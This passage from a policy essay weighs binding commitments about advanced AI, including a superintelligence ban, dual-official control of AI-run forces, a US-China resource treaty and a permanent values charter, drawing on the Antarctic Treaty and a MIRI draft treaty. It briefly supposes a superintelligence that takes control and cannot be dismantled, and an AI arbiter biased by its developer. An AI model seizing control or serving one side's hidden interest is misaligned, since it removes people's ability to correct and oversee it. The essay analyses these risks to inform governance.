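The main worry in Forethought's paper is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough to make them. Regret at an outcome doesn't show that a decision was unwise, since one side loses by any insurance contract and both know this when they sign. It is more serious to discover that one reasoned poorly at the time. Someone might sell her claim to future resources because she can't imagine what she would do with more than she has, and later think of many good uses for them. If AI does most of the work by then, she will also be unable to earn back what she sold. Societies forbid children to marry or sign long employment contracts to protect them from similar errors of judgment.

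Some people would understand such deals much better than others. In the 1990s Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. A few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. The sellers made a permanent decision about something new to them in the middle of a crisis, without anyone forcing them or capturing their minds. People who sign agreements about AI in the next few years may do the same.

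Forethought still favours allowing some early deals and considers several protections. Signers might have to pass a test of whether they understand what they are giving up, although people would disagree about what counts as understanding. A simpler protection is to cap commitments at, say, a tenth of what a person may eventually own, so that even after a foolish bargain, people who know more could decide what to do with the rest.

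## Four possible AI commitments tested against the argument

A cap on what people can sign away limits how much they lose by a foolish commitment, and a way out limits how long the loss lasts. The crew untied Ulysses once the ship had passed the island. A permanent rule has no point of release, so it cannot meet the release premise, however wise it is. Its defenders may reply that some dangers never pass, since someone will always want to seize power. But a rule against a permanent danger needs some other defence, because the Ulysses argument depends on the lapse being temporary. The crew could ignore his protests partly because they expected him to recover.

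### Five ways to end a binding

| Way out | Who decides that the lapse is over | How someone could capture the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | The drafters, in advance | Wait for the date and be the strongest party when it comes |
| Scheduled review | The delegates to the review | Control enough delegations, or threaten to leave |
| Stated finding | Whoever makes the finding | Choose the experts, or redefine what they have to find |
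| Supermajority after a delay | Later voters or legislators | Use the delay to persuade, bribe or replace them |
| Voiding by an arbiter | A court, a trusted person or an AI model | Appoint or train the arbiter, or control what it learns |

A commitment with an expiry date ends automatically, so there is no decision for anyone to corrupt. But it ends whether or not the danger has passed. Forethought warns that rivals who know when their agreement will end may start racing again beforehand to negotiate the next one from a stronger position. Expiry dates are safer where nobody gains by being stronger when the commitment ends, as with the five-year limit on overriding parts of Canada's Charter.

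A scheduled review leaves the rule in force unless people agree to change it. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, has no expiry date. The governments that manage Antarctica can amend it at any time if they all agree. Since June 1991, thirty years after the treaty came into force, any of them can also call a review conference. A majority there can propose changes, but the managing governments must still all ratify them. If they have not done so within two years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. A government that blocks a change therefore risks the others leaving, which it did not before 1991.

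No government called a conference in 1991, and the treaty went sixty years without a formal amendment, as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes. The approach of 1991 still had some effect. In *Polar Prospects* (1989), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged the date less significant than some people claimed, but saw an advantage in having rules for mining in place before it.

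Those rules did not last. In 1988 the governments adopted a convention that assumed mining could be compatible with protecting the environment. The next year Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, refused to sign it, and France supported him. In October 1991 the governments adopted the Madrid Protocol, which bans mining. If they had made the 1988 convention unamendable, they would have entrenched a view they gave up just over three years later.

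The Antarctic mining ban combines a delay, a supermajority and a stated condition. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains that the ban has no time limit, although many people think it ends after fifty years. Until 2048, lifting it requires unanimity among the managing governments. After that, any of them can call a conference, where a majority can approve a change if it includes three quarters of the 26 governments that adopted the protocol. Three quarters of the managing governments must then ratify the change, including all of the original 26. A legal regime to control mining must also be in force before the ban can be lifted.

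Each of the 26 therefore keeps a veto, but using it to block strictly regulated mining could lead other countries to leave and mine without any rules. At American insistence, the drafters let a country withdraw on two years' notice if an approved change has not come into force within three years.

It is easy to check whether a mining treaty is in force, but harder to check a finding that something is safe. The people who know most about its safety may also profit from the finding.

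Arbiters have the same problem. Courts already void contracts for duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, though not for poor judgment alone, and Forethought thinks AI could help them apply wider grounds. It also describes how two people who bet on a moral question might choose an AI model to settle the bet. They would pick a developer they both roughly trusted, agree on the question's wording and the date for asking it, and require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. The parties to an agreement could choose an arbiter with power to void it in the same way. But a developer who secretly favoured one side could release that side from its promise by changing how the model weighed evidence.

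### The six premises applied

The table judges a simple version of each commitment.

| Premise | Ban on superintelligence until conditions are met | No AI-run force under one person | Power-sharing treaty with renegotiation | Permanent charter of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Partly met: a race is predictable, a loss of judgment less so | Met: rulers have often abused sole command | Partly met: the winner's temptation is predictable, but it is not a lapse | Fails: nobody can tell which later changes will be lapses |
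| Authority | Doubtful: people may judge better later | Met if one person has captured the state | Fails: the winner will be thinking clearly | Fails: later people may simply disagree |
| Identity | Partly met: it also binds people who never agreed | Mostly fails: it restrains would-be rulers | Partly met: other countries have no say | Fails: nearly all the people it binds are unborn |
| Execution | Fails: the Statement names no enforcer | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
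| Release | Partly met: it has conditions but no judge | Fails if the rule is permanent | Met, at a price | Fails |
| Proportion | Disputed | Met, with an exception for urgent defence | Met if both sides dislike risk | Fails |

### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should stay in place until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and under control and the public strongly supports it. Its supporters include Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), as well as Steve Bannon. The Statement soon had over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

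The signatories disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in an earlier letter. The text allows both readings, because the prohibition would last until someone met the conditions, which could happen in five years or never.

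The call for a prohibition does not specify who decides whether its conditions have been met. AI companies employ many of the scientists whose consensus would count, and those scientists could become rich if the ban ended. Public support is also hard to measure. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports a poll by the institute in which 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but someone can want regulation and still want their country to develop it first. If sponsors of a ban can overinterpret a poll this much, companies with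 very persuasive AI systems could probably do the same to oppose it.

The announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, while the Statement refers to *essentially all* of them. Under the Statement's wording, a company might claim its model was exempt because it was still bad at a few tasks.

The ban fails most clearly on execution. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts a workable version that illustrates his objection. The treaty would forbid training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic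 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and would require approval for training runs above 10^22. Anyone with more than the equivalent of sixteen advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them.

The treaty would also ban some research, along with teaching or publishing it. Better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developers would no longer need approval. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the limit last.

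The draft treaty already needs revision. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much just by running. Amodei has since said that AI systems are helping to build their successors, so a treaty would now also have to control how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues expected this to be more invasive.

Their suggested release conditions are more specific than the Statement's. They include several years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously. But an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes, so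 that the treaty can adapt quickly. The two governments that declared the danger over might then control the project that built the first superintelligence. A body with no part in the project could instead decide whether the danger is over, and other countries could vote on whether to accept its decision.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the treaty's surveillance powers. They answer that, without a treaty, between one and ten people would probably control superintelligence.

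The treaty would make the premise of execution hold if its inspections worked, but it would not do the same for the premise of authority, so its supporters do better to rely on the collective action problem among developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

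*The Perpetual Technological Cage*, an essay by another signatory, argues that everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. This reason for a ban doesn't involve self-binding. People may likewise restrain a neighbour who stores explosives without first showing that he will lose his judgment. If this is the justification, supporters have to prove that the danger outweighs the losses from the ban, including delayed cures and wealth.

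### No AI-run force under one person

A head of state who commanded an army of obedient AI systems would not need soldiers' consent to stay in power. A rule to prevent this could require every AI-run army, police force or intelligence agency to get approval from at least two independent officials before using force or changing its chain of command.

The number of officials who decide on an order affects how often they get it wrong. Suppose each official, deciding independently, has a 5 per cent chance of backing an illegal order and a 5 per cent chance of refusing a legitimate one. If one official is in charge, the force carries out 5 per cent of illegal orders and fails to carry out 5 per cent of legitimate ones. If two officials must both agree, only 0.25 per cent of illegal orders get through, but the officials block almost 10 per cent of legitimate ones. If any two of three can approve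 an order, both error rates are about 0.7 per cent, much lower than with one official. This advantage disappears if a president can appoint and dismiss all three.

The rule mostly fails the identity premise, and no redesign would change that, since its purpose is to restrain people who might never agree to it. A president who signed it would bind his successors as well as himself. The permanent version also fails the premise of release. The legislature could fix this by allowing amendments through a procedure that no single person controls, such as a vote by two successive parliaments. It could also let the force respond to an attack within agreed limits before the officials had time to confer.

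The rule has a better justification than self-binding. Almost everyone would be ruled by such a force, so almost everyone has a reason to accept the restriction. Even someone who would love to command the force should accept the restriction before knowing who the commander will be, because it will almost certainly be someone else.

### A power-sharing treaty

An agreement between the United States and China to share future resources does not meet the premise of authority, because the side that pulls ahead will be thinking clearly. Such an agreement is justified in the same way as insurance.

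Staged renegotiation meets the premise of release but makes the insurance worth less. In Forethought's example, a permanent even split of the 10,000 units gives each country 5,000. Suppose instead that the split expires, and that by then one of the countries has a 90 per cent chance of winning a race. If each then gets the least it would accept plus half the surplus, the stronger country gets about 6,990 units and the weaker about 3,010. A country that does not yet know which it will be would value this prospect about as much as a guaranteed 4,590 units.

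That is a small loss for the chance to correct a bad treaty. But if the stronger country takes all the surplus, the prospect is worth only about 160 units, hardly better than the original gamble's 100. Each country therefore has a strong incentive to race before the talks.

One remedy, suggested by the Antarctic Treaty, is to keep the old terms in force until both sides agree on new ones. Because failed talks would not end the agreement, a country would gain less by being ahead on a particular day. Either side could still walk out, so the agreement would also have to keep each from becoming strong enough to leave safely.

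Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow in proportion and retaliate against small breaches before these added up. This works only if each can observe the other's growth, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Limits on defences may also help. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles so that the United States and the Soviet Union would both stay vulnerable and have less reason to attack. The countries might also come to depend on each other by merging some functions, as members of the European Union merged their trade policies. Forethought worries that these measures would be of little use if a country secretly built whatever it needed to break away.

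### A permanent charter of values

Suppose a world government instructs its AI systems to permanently promote one religion or one theory of what makes a life go well. The instruction would bind countless people who had no part in writing it, many of whom would reject its values after careful thought. It therefore fails the premises of authority, identity and release. It also fails the premise of proportion unless the government is almost certain that it is right, because the instruction gives up every later chance to correct a mistake.

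A redesign could keep part of the permanent charter. Forethought points out that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. A charter of this kind would resist coups, neglect and gradual drift in its AI systems, but living people could amend it after open debate. The whole population would have to make that decision, since otherwise the few who could amend the charter would rule everyone else. The result would be an unusually well-protected constitution, which is reasonable to want, but it would no longer be permanent.

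Anyone who insists on a permanent charter has to argue that its values are correct. Forethought thinks institutions that reflect seriously on philosophy might reach similar conclusions from very different starting points. If so, and if the charter's values are correct, later people would probably accept them without being forced to. If careful people will keep disagreeing, the charter imposes one side's answer on the rest. Permanence would be useful mainly if the values were correct and later people lost the ability or freedom to think well about them.

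### Whether a captor could use the way out

The best defence of permanence is that a captured people can also use any procedure that lets a free people release itself from a commitment. A dictator can appoint the scientists who declare a technology safe, fill the parliament that votes twice, or retrain the AI arbiter. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it. The vote was 444 to 94, well over the two thirds that the constitution required, but the government had arrested or driven out the Communist members, and storm troopers had surrounded the building.

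The risk that a captor will get a good rule lifted grows with time. If the chance is 1 per cent in each decade, the rule has a 63 per cent chance of falling within a thousand years and a 95 per cent chance within three thousand. A single failure may be irreversible, because nobody can dismantle a superintelligence that has taken control, and a dictator with a loyal AI army may never lose power. Forethought accepts that some kinds of stability may be crucial to liberal democracy's long-run survival. On this view, a people should give up its own power to lift the rule so that nobody can use that power in the people's name.

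The same arithmetic also counts against permanent rules. If people have a 1 per cent chance in each decade of learning that a rule does serious harm, they have a 63 per cent chance of learning it within a thousand years, and a permanent rule would prevent them from acting on it.

A captor can also break a rule that he has no legal way to change. An unamendable clause in the constitution would hardly have stopped the storm troopers. To stop them, a permanent rule would need an enforcer that no government could overrule, such as the AI-run institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe. But a captor who took control while people were building the enforcer could make his own rules permanent, and nobody could lawfully remove them.

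The defenders are right that some mistakes are worse than others. If a ban on superintelligence stays in force ten years too long, people lose ten years of benefits, but if they lift it too early, they may lose everything. Suppose that lifting it wrongly is a hundred times as bad as wrongly keeping it for another decade. People should then lift it only if they are more than 99 per cent sure that doing so is safe. This justifies a slow and demanding procedure in which several independent bodies must all agree, but it justifies a permanent ban only if no evidence could ever make people sure enough.

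A permanent rule is easiest to defend when it protects people's ability to correct their other mistakes, as a ban on abolishing elections does. Even then, later generations would need some freedom to decide what counts as an election, particularly if some voters are minds that can copy themselves.
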